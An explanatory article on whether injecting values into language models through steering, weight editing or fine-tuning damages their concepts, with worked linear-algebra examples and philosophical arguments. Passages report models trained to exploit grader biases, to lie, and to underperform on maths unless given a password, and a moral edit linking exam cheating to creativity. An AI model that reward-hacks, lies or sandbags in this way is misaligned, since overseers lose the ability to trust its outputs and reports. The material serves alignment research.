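# Does injecting values into a trained AI model damage the concepts it relies on?

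## What it means to inject a value into a trained model

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using billions of numbers that its developer has set by training it on written material. Developers usually then change how the trained model behaves, for instance to make it more polite or more honest, and researchers often describe this as giving the model values. They use the word more loosely than moral philosophers do. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a definition from Huang and colleagues (2025), who describe values as "normative considerations that influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry". In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) treat values as behavioural traits that show in a model's text, because frameworks made for people assume agency and stable preferences.

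A trained model also holds representations, which are patterns of numbers that stand for something, such as a word, a fact or a moral quality. The relations among them (which ones lie close together, vary together or follow from others) make up the model's conceptual structure. Many abilities draw on the same representations, so a change meant to make the model more honest might also disturb how it handles promises, mistakes or fiction.

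Suppose a developer wants a model to value honesty more. Honesty differs from accuracy, since a model can be wrong without lying. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) count a model's statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The developer could add numbers to the model's internal state while it runs, calculate and apply a change to some of its stored numbers, train it on examples of honest answers, or train it on articles and stories that explain what honesty is and why it matters.

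### Inside a layer

A model's weights are stored numbers. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. When a user types a question, the model turns it into lists of numbers and passes these through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights and adds up the results. The numbers each layer produces are called activations, and they differ with every input. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

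For example, the activation (1, 2) might enter a layer whose weights give a first output of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and a second of 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so (2, 1) goes on to the next layer. (Real layers also apply a non-linear step, omitted here.) If activations at this point lie further along the direction (0.6, 0.8) when the model answers honestly, then (0.6, 0.8) is a feature direction, one along which a property increases. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the activation's position along that direction, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, computes a similar sum and compares it with a threshold. If honest answers mostly score above 3 and dishonest ones below, the probe classifies an answer that scores 2 as dishonest.

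Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the same sum of products divided by the product of the two lengths, and it runs from 1 for identical directions through 0 for directions at right angles to −1 for opposites. If bluntness increases along (1, 0), its cosine similarity with the honesty direction is 0.6. Adding two units of honesty to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.2, 2.6). This raises the honesty score from 2 to 4, past the threshold, but it also raises the bluntness score from 2 to 3.2. An unintended change like this in another property is called spillover. The score for a property at right angles to honesty, along (0.8, −0.6), would not change.

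The read-out is the way later computation turns the activation into an answer. In the example, it might be a rule that the model admits a mistake whenever the honesty score exceeds 3.

### Four ways to make a model more honest

The most direct method is activation steering, in which the developer chooses a vector and adds it to the model's activations as it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, wrote 50 scenarios in which a user asks a model about an error it made in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, answer each one twice, once under an instruction to report truthfully and once under an instruction to deflect. They then trained a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, which gave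 them an honesty direction. Shifting activations along this direction only when they fell on the dishonest side of the probe's threshold raised the model's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. Adding the same vector everywhere lowered the model's results on all three tests of general ability that they ran.

Weight editing is a calculated change to selected weights, meant to alter one association and leave the rest alone. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, was developed for editing facts. It looks for the layer at which a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, and rewrites weights there so that the model places the tower in Rome. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applies the same format to moral judgments. In one of its more than 1,200 test items, the edit makes the model link "cheating on an exam" to creativity instead of dishonesty, the link it would normally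 make. A developer who wanted more honesty would have to write it in this way as a series of judgments on separate actions.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, with an algorithm choosing how to change its weights. The developer supplies examples, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to them. Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts that encourage deception, paired with honest replies. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five test settings, some of which used models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie. It reached 65% when the prompt also encouraged honesty.

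The least direct method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the developer generates texts where a fact or a value holds and trains the model on them. The texts need not show the model answering anyone. One of the test models that Wang and colleagues used was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, first trained on invented documents that described 52 biases of the automatic graders used in training, including a bias toward recipes that contain chocolate. Its makers then trained it directly to exploit 47 of these biases, and it went on to seek the graders' approval more generally. Because the model received both kinds of training, this case does not isolate the effect of the documents.

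It is tempting to treat the vector and the edit as surgery and the other two as education. But fine-tuning also changes weights, usually many more of them than an edit does. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the whole family into one equation. An ordinary layer computes Wh + b, where h is the incoming activation, W the weights and b a fixed offset. An intervention turns this into

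(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where ΔW and Δb are the changes and m₁ and m₂ set their strength. Steering alters only b, so every input receives the same push. Fine-tuning can alter W, and then the push depends on the input. If the weight of 1 in the example above became 2.2, the layer's first output would grow by 1.2 when the first input is 1, by 3.6 when it is 3, and not at all when it is 0. With steering and with fine-tuning alike, Xu and colleagues found that a stronger push made the target trait likelier and the text less coherent.

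So steering and editing differ from fine-tuning in degree and in how ΔW and Δb are determined. In steering and editing, the developer computes them from a view about where the model represents honesty. The fine-tuning algorithm instead finds whatever change brings the output closer to the examples, and the developer may never learn what that change was.

Adding a vector to a model's activations can produce much the same result as fine-tuning it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. A single vector extracted from the add-on matched the fine-tuned model on the task when applied at early layers, though its results varied more and generalised worse. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained vectors came close to full fine-tuning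 on mathematics. The paper explains this with the working assumption that a vector can amplify features a network already has but cannot create new ones. Results from image and video generators are consistent with that assumption. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), vectors reproduced the gains from training by reward, but recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain from fine-tuning a model to draw six fictional people. If the same holds for values, the choice of method should matter less for honesty, which any model trained on human writing already represents somehow, than for a value that is new to the model.

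How the vector is built matters too. Wang and colleagues also tried an honesty vector, which did worse than fine-tuning, but they built it from a single pair of contrasting transcripts at a middle layer. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the earlier poor record of honesty steering to the data used to build the vector and the choice of layer.

### Uses of the phrase "value injection"

"Injecting a value" into a model has no settled meaning. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, fine-tuned a model with LoRA on arguments and questionnaire answers so that it would respond to surveys as people with a given profile of values would, and called this the "Value Injection Method". Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, use "value injection" for a system that leaves the base model frozen and has a separate model rewrite its answers. They call this approach "externalist",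 in contrast to "internalist" methods that alter a model's parameters or internal states. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, alter internal states by adding value vectors to activations, but use another name for their method. Arora and colleagues use "value induction" for training models on pairs of better and worse answers.

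The worry about damaged concepts applies to value injection in the narrower sense of imposing a value or behaviour on a trained model by writing directly to its weights or activations, rather than having it learn the value from examples or text. Steering and weight editing fit this definition, but VISA and the fine-tuning of Kang and colleagues do not.

### Three kinds of damage

A model's behaviour is a poor guide to what has gone wrong inside it. Arora and colleagues trained models towards 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception, and training towards each value made the models more validating and sycophantic. This could be because the training distorted the models' concept of honesty, because the models now use intact concepts differently, or because they picked up the tone of the training examples.

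Injecting a value could change the geometry of the representations. In the two-number example, honesty and bluntness would end up at a different angle, or honest and dishonest answers would no longer separate along (0.6, 0.8). Researchers can check for this by comparing cosine similarities before and after the intervention, and by testing whether a probe trained on the original model still works on the changed one. Herbster and colleagues found indirect evidence that the geometry held in one case. Fine-tuning on risky financial data had lowered a Llama model's MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The original model's honesty vector still raised the changed model's score to 79.4%, and they conclude that the fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. It could still have rotated partly, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the new direction would deliver 60% of its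 push along it.

The model's behaviour had still changed, so something else must have changed too, either where its activations fell along the honesty direction or the read-out. A changed read-out can produce a different answer from the same representation. If the threshold in the example drops from 3 to 1.5, the same activation, with its score of 2, now leads the model to admit its mistake. To detect a changed read-out, an experimenter holds the representations fixed, or confirms that factual questions about the same concepts still get the same answers, and then looks for changed choices.

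In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) injected values into a small model whose read-out can be inspected. The model reads descriptions of two workshops and works out how many people each would help and whether the organisers had promised or formally pledged to run it. It then scores each workshop as the number of people plus a weight for the commitment. Training had set that weight at about 12 for a promise and 24 for a pledge, and Ji cut these to 2.5 and 4.5. The edited model broke an ordinary promise in every case where an unpromised workshop would help three to six more people, and a formal pledge in 83.3% of cases where the alternative would help five or six more. At smaller gaps, it kept commitments as often as before. Its factual accuracy also stayed the same, which the design guaranteed because the edit did not change the part that reads the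 descriptions. Ji notes that it is an open question whether large language models keep concepts and priorities in such cleanly separable parts.

Another of Ji's experiments shows how a shortcut can look like a changed value. Ji altered a classifier so that it answered "which option should the group choose?" with the computation it used for "which option helps more people?". It went from never choosing the larger group in a conflict to always choosing it, and its factual accuracy stayed intact. But when Ji scored the same answers against a rule that a promise should be kept even if breaking it would help one or two more people, the edited classifier failed every such case because it had stopped weighing promises.

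A new value may also stay unconnected to the model's other beliefs, even where geometry and read-out have survived. *Did you lie*, a LessWrong post on lie detectors, considers a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may now believe the claim, it may be lying and still believe the sky is blue, or it may have learned to make the claim by reflex, with no sense of asserting anything false. The post reports a survey of seven families of open models trained to lie or conceal. For most of the families, the survey found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

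No single number measures whether a model has really taken on an injected value. Researchers check whether its answers stay consistent when they reword the question, remove the pressure to answer one way, or ask the model to judge its own statement. For this reason, Ripa and Davies supply reworded prompts with each of their moral edits, along with neighbouring prompts that the edit should not affect. A model that really had come to see exam cheating as creative should also judge the person who cheats differently. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on a model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They had the model continue the conversation in the user's voice after it gave a solution. The imagined user objected that the solution was wrong 77% of the time when it was wrong and 40% of the time when it was correct.

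## Arguments over whether values can be changed while concepts stay fixed

Whether a value comes apart from the concepts it refers to is an old question in philosophy, and AI theorists took it up before anyone was editing large language models. Suppose a developer is building a writing assistant for crime novelists and wants it to stop objecting to cruel scenes. The developer decides to change the model's evaluation of cruelty from bad to neutral, and nothing else. A pessimist about value injection would argue as follows:

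1. A model's values refer to concepts it has learned. It cannot disfavour cruelty without a representation of cruelty.
2. Some of these concepts are partly evaluative. To call an act cruel is to describe it and also to condemn it.
3. The model's inferences use the evaluation as well as the description. From "that was cruel" it infers that the victim has a grievance and that the culprit owes an apology.
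4. Value injection overwrites the evaluation and leaves those inferences as they were.
5. So the injection either alters the concept of cruelty or leaves it at odds with the inferences that use it.

If the model's concept of cruelty changed, it would make mistakes about which acts are cruel, whereas if only its values changed, it would rate a beating as neutral but still predict that the attacker will apologise.

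The argument is strongest when an injection reverses an evaluation. Training a model to be more honest strengthens an evaluation that its inferences already rely on. One of the CounterMoral edits links exam cheating to creativity, which conflicts with far more of the model's inferences. Hardly anyone disputes that values refer to concepts, but people disagree about whether any concept is itself evaluative, and whether changing an evaluation has to overwrite anything the concept needs.

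### Thick concepts

Philosophers call concepts such as kind, tactful, selfish and cruel "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Väyrynen (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thick Ethical Concepts*, contrasts them with thin concepts such as good and wrong, which evaluate without describing much. The label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

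The philosopher R. M. Hare held that a word like "cruel" has a descriptive meaning and an evaluative one, and that a speaker can keep the description while dropping the evaluation. Without the condemnation, "cruel" would still mean something like "causes suffering on purpose or with indifference". On that view, a developer could easily change a model's values while leaving its concepts intact.

John McDowell doubted that a suitable description always exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* covers his "disentangling argument", among others. A field surgeon who operates without anaesthetic because there is none causes far more pain than a boy who mimics a classmate's stammer, yet only the boy is cruel. Leaving a dog in a hot car can also be cruel, as can a compliment meant to hurt. Perhaps only someone who understands why people condemn these cruel acts can see what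 they have in common. A person without that understanding could memorise a list of cruel acts but not extend it to new ones.

If the same holds for a language model, erasing the evaluation would leave it competent on familiar examples but unreliable on new ones. But McDowell was writing about what a person could master. A network with billions of weights might store a boundary between cruel acts and others that is too irregular for anyone to put into words, and so not need the evaluation to identify cruel acts. Or it might have learned to rely on the evaluation because it already had a representation of good and bad, and using it was easier. Researchers cannot settle through philosophy which of these training produces, but they can measure how good and bad are linked to other concepts inside a model.

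Williams agreed that the description and the evaluation in a thick concept do not simply separate, but he accepted that an observer could understand a community's thick concept without sharing its values. An anthropologist can learn to apply a village's idea of blasphemy, and predict what the villagers will call blasphemous, by imagining their point of view.

To predict the next line of a novel or a court report, a language model has to represent the fact that people condemn cruelty. Whether it avoids cruelty in its own advice is a separate matter. An injection that changed only the advice would leave its concept of cruelty as intact as the anthropologist's. If the injection instead overwrote the fact that people condemn cruelty, the assistant could not explain why a villain's neighbours stopped speaking to him.

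Other critics of McDowell go further. Väyrynen has argued elsewhere that condemnation is not part of the meaning of "cruel" and that listeners infer it from how people use the word. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka defended a version of Hare's two-part view in which the description can itself include an evaluation. On their account, courage is roughly accepting a risk for the sake of something good enough to justify it. Changing what a model counts as good would then change which acts it counts as courageous, even if nobody had edited its representation of courage.

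The claim that some concepts are partly evaluative therefore holds only in a weaker form. The model may need to represent the evaluation to apply the concept, but the evaluation does not have to guide its choices. How much damage an injection does then depends on whether the model separates the evaluations it uses to apply concepts from those that guide its choices.

### Orthogonality and retargeting

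The opposing view usually starts from Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, supports it with a story about an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out which plans produce the most paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning, so wanting paperclips need not make it less capable.

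Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that agents with strange goals can exist, from a strong form, that pursuing such a goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to the name because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim than that such agents are possible.

Even the strong form leaves open the pessimist's view that injecting values damages concepts. It implies that two models could have the same knowledge and opposite values, but they might differ in millions of weights, so it does not follow that a developer can turn one into the other with a small edit.

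In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes a procedure he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that researchers have very good tools for reading what goes on inside a network. They would first find the AI's own concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. Then they would find the process by which the AI searches for plans and rewire it to aim at that concept.

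The procedure assumes that the AI already has a concept close to the intended target. Wentworth bases this assumption on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different learners facing the same world arrive at many of the same concepts. The procedure also assumes that the AI makes decisions through a general-purpose search, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to reach it, and that the goal can be replaced without rebuilding the rest of the system. Ji's workshop-scoring model had a simple version of this layout, with the weight on a promise stored separately from the part that read the descriptions. However, the model did no searching, and Ji had designed the layout, so nobody had to discover it.

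One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that the systems that matter will work this way, because a system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of its intelligence would then lie in how it came up with them. Giving it a new goal would not give it better plans to choose from.

A reply pointed out that some shortcuts work for any goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to any destination ignores the walls but gives a rough estimate of how far there is to go. The same thread noted that people take on arbitrary tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. To keep an AI this flexible, researchers would change the goal of only its outermost search and leave it free to set itself smaller problems along the way.

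Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win. Suppose someone wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board. The search would still run, but the rules for judging moves and the stored table of endgames would be useless. "Strong position" works rather like a thick concept here, since it describes the board from the standpoint of a player who wants to win. Retargeting would leave that concept undamaged, but the program would play the new game worse than one trained on it from the start, because training built its concepts for another purpose.

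Wentworth himself did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thought that the target might not exist in the AI as a single concept, so researchers would probably have to write it out in the AI's internal language, and that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the right concepts might exist inside the AI but still be very fuzzy.

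### Attaching a value to an existing concept

Steven Byrnes made a similar proposal that does not depend on a search. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, considers a future AI built on the same principles as the human brain. He describes one part of the brain (roughly the cortex) as producing thoughts and another (roughly the basal ganglia) as giving each thought a valence, a score for how appealing it is. The AI would likewise have a learned model of the world and a separate value function to score its thoughts.

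Byrnes gives the example of a person whose greatest hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The person comes to love the moon without learning anything new about it. They gaze at it, collect moon-themed trading cards and would oppose any villain planning to blow it up. Byrnes models a thought's valence as a kind of weighted average of the valences of its parts. If the moon accounts for half of the thought "a moon poster on my wall", raising the moon's valence by 10 raises the thought's valence by 5 without changing the concepts of posters and walls.

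The plan applies this to an AI that has already learned what people mean by "human flourishing". Researchers would find the activity associated with that concept, perhaps by recording the AI while it watches a video of someone saying the words. They would then edit the value function to give that activity a very high valence. Byrnes suggests they might also set the valence of everything else to zero.

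Byrnes's plan injects a value by changing only the score attached to flourishing, leaving the representation of flourishing unchanged. The plan shows that, at least in a system with a separate value function, a value can be imposed directly without overwriting something a concept needs, contrary to what the pessimist's argument assumes.

A value attached to one concept could still extend to another, even if both concepts stay intact. In the earlier two-number example, a value function that adds up activations along the honesty direction would give a purely blunt thought 60% of the valence of a purely honest one, so the AI would favour bluntness too.

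Byrnes himself says he does not know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and many of his doubts are about the concept. The researchers might pick out "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'" by mistake, and he would want them to check what else sets off the same activity. The AI might also not see people as human if they had transformed themselves with technology, and might try to prevent them from existing.

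If every other valence were set to zero, the AI might not recharge its batteries, for example, because it would see nothing appealing in doing so. Byrnes suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while the AI learns to value whatever serves flourishing. But the AI would then come to value those means for their own sake, and on reflection it might prefer them to flourishing. Byrnes is also unsure what would happen when new knowledge splits the concept of flourishing into parts that no longer belong together, and he writes that the plan for that case is "to just hope for the best".

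He does argue that the AI would not fool itself. Someone who loves the moon would not choose to believe that the moon is a paper disc on the ceiling, because that plan would be unappealing by their present values. A commenter replied that the same mechanism can preserve a mistake. If someone's values already count the paper disc as the moon, learning the truth would mean protecting a distant rock, which their present values give them little reason to want. An injected value might make a poor concept harder to correct in this way.

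*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) is more favourable and ranks the plan among the two most specific and practical it considers. Byrnes was still cautious in late 2025, when he listed it in *My AGI safety research* (2025) as one of "two sketchy plans". He also warned from the start that the plan is probably irrelevant to AI very different from the kind it was designed for. A language model may not have a separate part that scores its thoughts, so a developer following the plan would first have to find something that does this.

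### Obliqueness

Jessica Taylor thinks neat separations of this kind are unlikely in any advanced mind. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor (2024) rejects both orthogonality and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same values. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change agents' values without making them converge.

One of her arguments starts from decision theory, where an agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Someone who thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, and cares equally about both, can make the same bets as someone who thinks they are equally likely and cares twice as much about rain. Their bets alone are therefore not enough to separate their beliefs from their values.

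Taylor also draws on Logical Induction, a mathematical model of a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements before it can prove them. When a statement can never be proved or disproved, the reasoner keeps adjusting its probability to fit its other beliefs, but different reasoners can settle on different probabilities. Taylor expects values to behave in much the same way. There is also evidence from people. Someone who thinks hard about ethics may come to act differently, and Taylor sees no part of the brain that holds values and is unaffected by language or reflection.

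*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) extends Taylor's argument. It accepts that an intelligent paperclip-maker could exist, but argues that competition would favour agents whose goals include becoming more intelligent, because an agent with a fixed target such as paperclips must keep translating that target as its picture of the world changes.

Critics replied that Taylor had shown less than she claimed. One commenter thought her argument left the weak form of orthogonality intact, because an agent of any intelligence could still reach any coherent goal by some path of learning. That commenter estimated the angle between intelligence and values at about 60 degrees, where 90 would mean full independence. Taylor had guessed 3, though she concedes that it is unclear what such a number would measure. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and ethics, argued that if superintelligent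 systems can still end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which values people give them.

Taylor's examples mostly describe knowledge changing values, as when learning physics unsettles a person's belief in free will and morality, whereas value injection changes the value first. If beliefs and values share the same mechanisms, injection may well disturb beliefs too, but Taylor does not show how much. Human brains are also weak evidence about a language model, whose parts a researcher can inspect directly.

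### When the concepts change first

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc studies the reverse problem, in which the value stays fixed and the concepts change. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, its goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is an agent's account of what exists).

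De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state in the new account into the old one and score it by the old goal. If the translation is good, the agent can convert a state from the new account to the old one, work out what an action would do there, convert the result back, and get roughly what the new account predicts directly. The same test applies starting from the old account. His program searches for the pair of translations, one in each direction, that minimizes the total mismatch.

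He tried it on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent starts with a model of the corridor that has four cells, then learns that there are five. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. This preserved the goal, with a score of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for every other cell. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same translation would have given that cell a score of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5, making the goal less precise.

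De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Taylor objects more fundamentally that some distortion is unavoidable. She argues that translation is easy when a new theory agrees with the old one and adds detail, but physics has not developed that way. Choosing how to measure the distortion also seems to her a matter of preference. Wei Dai answered that the lack of a solution so far is very weak evidence that none exists.

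If a developer keeps training a model after injecting a value, the further training could reshape the concept that the value refers to, even if the injection did no harm.

### What an experiment would find

Suppose researchers take the crime novelists' assistant after its injection and test it on stories unlike any it has seen. They ask which acts are cruel and how the characters would react, and then what the assistant itself would advise. The positions lead to different expectations:

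| Position | Judgments about cruelty and people's reactions | The assistant's own advice |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell, applied to models | Reliable on familiar cases, poor on new ones | Changes, but erratically on new cases |
| Hare | Unchanged | Changes |
| Wentworth | Unchanged | Changes where the model searches for plans, less where it relies on habits built for the old goal |
| Byrnes | Unchanged at first | Changes most where cruelty is a large part of the thought |
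| Taylor | Some shift along with the value | Changes, and shifts again as the model learns more |

The weak orthogonality thesis does not belong in the table because it concerns which agents could exist, not the result of a single edit. Wentworth's and Byrnes's rows apply only if the model has the internal organisation each of them assumes. If the model's judgments about cruelty got worse after an edit, the model might lack that organisation, or the researchers might just have edited the wrong place.

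An assistant's advice alone would not show which position is right. If the assistant stops objecting to a cruel scene, it may still care about people being hurt but no longer believe that the scene would hurt anyone.

A longer experiment would inject the value, teach the model new concepts in the same area and then repeat the tests. De Blanc's corridor suggests that the value should survive where the new concepts closely match the old ones and blur where they do not. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says it would count against its position if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they represent the world.

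## The mathematics of writing into shared representations

Whether a developer can change how a model evaluates cruelty without changing its concept of cruelty depends partly on where the model stores the two. A model recognises far more properties than a layer has numbers, so properties have to share numbers, and the developer can't simply overwrite one property and leave the rest untouched. At least in simple cases, we can use algebra to work out how changing one property affects the others when someone adds a vector to an activation, edits a weight matrix or trains the model further.

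### More features than dimensions

A network with only two numbers to represent five features must either ignore three of them or let all five overlap, because only two directions in a plane can be at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes both outcomes in very small networks. When the features were often present, the networks gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions like the corners of a regular pentagon. Researchers call this overlap "superposition".

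Such a network computes x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), in the notation of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The vector x lists how strongly each feature is present, and multiplying by W compresses that list into the smaller activation. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads the features back out, b adds fixed offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is trained to make its output x̂ close to x.

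Suppose the corners of the pentagon stand, in order, for honesty, bluntness, anger, fiction and politeness. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones −0.81. A text that is only honest scores 1 for honesty, 0.31 for bluntness and politeness, and −0.81 for anger and fiction. ReLU removes the negative scores, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s. However, a text that is both honest and angry scores only 0.19 for each of those concepts and 0.62 for bluntness, which is absent.

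This rarely matters if the features are rare. If each of the five appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 2% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with less harm.

A large model has much more room. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Concept directions are not random, however. Honesty and bluntness may overlap because they often occur together, rather than because the model ran out of space. This matters for value injection because overlap from shared meaning may support inferences the model should keep, while overlap from lack of space is only noise.

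### Spillover from steering

Let h be an activation, v a direction along which the target property increases, and u the direction for some other property, with u and v both of length 1. Steering with strength a replaces h with h + av. The reading along u becomes

u · (h + av) = u · h + a(u · v)

For vectors of length 1, u · v is their cosine similarity, so the spillover is a × cos(u, v). With a = 4, the other property's reading rises by 1.2 if the cosine similarity is 0.3 and by 0.06 if it is 0.016. In the pentagon, pushing honesty up by 4 raises bluntness and politeness by about 1.2 each and lowers anger and fiction by about 3.2 each.

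The formula is exact for a reading taken at the steered layer. Later layers include non-linear steps, so the formula is only a first-order approximation of what they compute, accurate for small pushes. In tests on two open models, Xu and colleagues found that the log-odds of the target concept rose roughly linearly under weak steering and then levelled off. They suppose that training leaves activations near a thin region of the space and that later layers handle only that region reliably, which would explain why strong steering makes text less coherent. They also treat the preference for a concept as independent of general competence, following earlier work that assumed concept directions are at right angles to one another. Under superposition, that can be only approximately true.

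Steering adds the same vector to every activation at the layer where it acts, so the differences between activations stay the same, as do the angles between u, v and every other feature direction. But it changes where the activations fall relative to the read-out's thresholds. An honesty vector can therefore make a model blunt even though its representations of honesty and bluntness are intact.

A developer who knows u can remove the spillover by steering along v − cos(u, v)u. In the example, bluntness no longer moves, and the push towards honesty keeps 1 − 0.3² = 91% of its strength. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, it would keep 64%. The developer can protect more properties in the same way, but each new direction may weaken the push further. In the pentagon, protecting any two features leaves no push, because their directions span the plane. The correction also risks removing part of the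 value itself. For example, a model with no added bluntness might be worse at telling people about their mistakes.

### How one edit reaches another association

ROME writes to the weights instead. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for feed-forward blocks, the parts of a model that process each word position separately. A block turns the incoming activation into a list of numbers called a key, then multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to get another list called a value, which here means stored content rather than a moral value. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that, given the key for "Space Needle", returns a value encoding the tower's location, Seattle.

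"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" looked for where a model recalls such facts by scrambling the subject's name with random noise, then restoring one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject. The new key k* is the average key at that word over a set of short texts. The new value v* is a vector optimised to make the model give the desired answer. The optimisation also penalises changes in how the model continues a sentence such as "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same sort of thing.

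The remaining step is to store the new pair while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V their values. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimises the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² among those that satisfy Ŵk* = v*. If the original W was the best fit without that condition, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the condition changes this to ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting one equation from the other, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

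Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C records which directions the old keys use most, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the raised T turns a column into a row. The numerator of Λ is the new value minus the old one. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this does to any other key k. Its value changes by p(v* − Wk*), where

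p = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

If p is 0, the other association does not change, and if p is 1, it receives the whole edit.

For example, suppose each key has two numbers and each value is a single number for how strongly the model condemns an act. Cheating on an exam has the key (1, 0), plagiarism (0.6, 0.8) and breaking a promise (0, 1). With W = (1, 0.5), the values are 1 for cheating and plagiarism and 0.5 for breaking a promise. A developer edits the value for cheating to −1, so that the model approves of it. In the simplest version, C is the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. The update is then (−2, 0), and p for plagiarism is 0.6. The value for plagiarism changes by 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, from 1 to −0.2, so the model mildly approves of plagiarism too.

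Computing C from the old keys reduces the leak where it can:

| How the developer computes C | Exam cheating | Plagiarism | Breaking a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity matrix | −1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| From the keys for exam cheating and plagiarism | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| From all three keys | −1 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

With two keys in two dimensions, the edit can leave the plagiarism association unchanged, but it then quadruples the condemnation of broken promises, which C left out. With three keys, every update changes some other association, and ROME uses the update with the smallest total squared change. Because C is computed from a sample of text, it gives little protection to associations that rarely appear in that sample.

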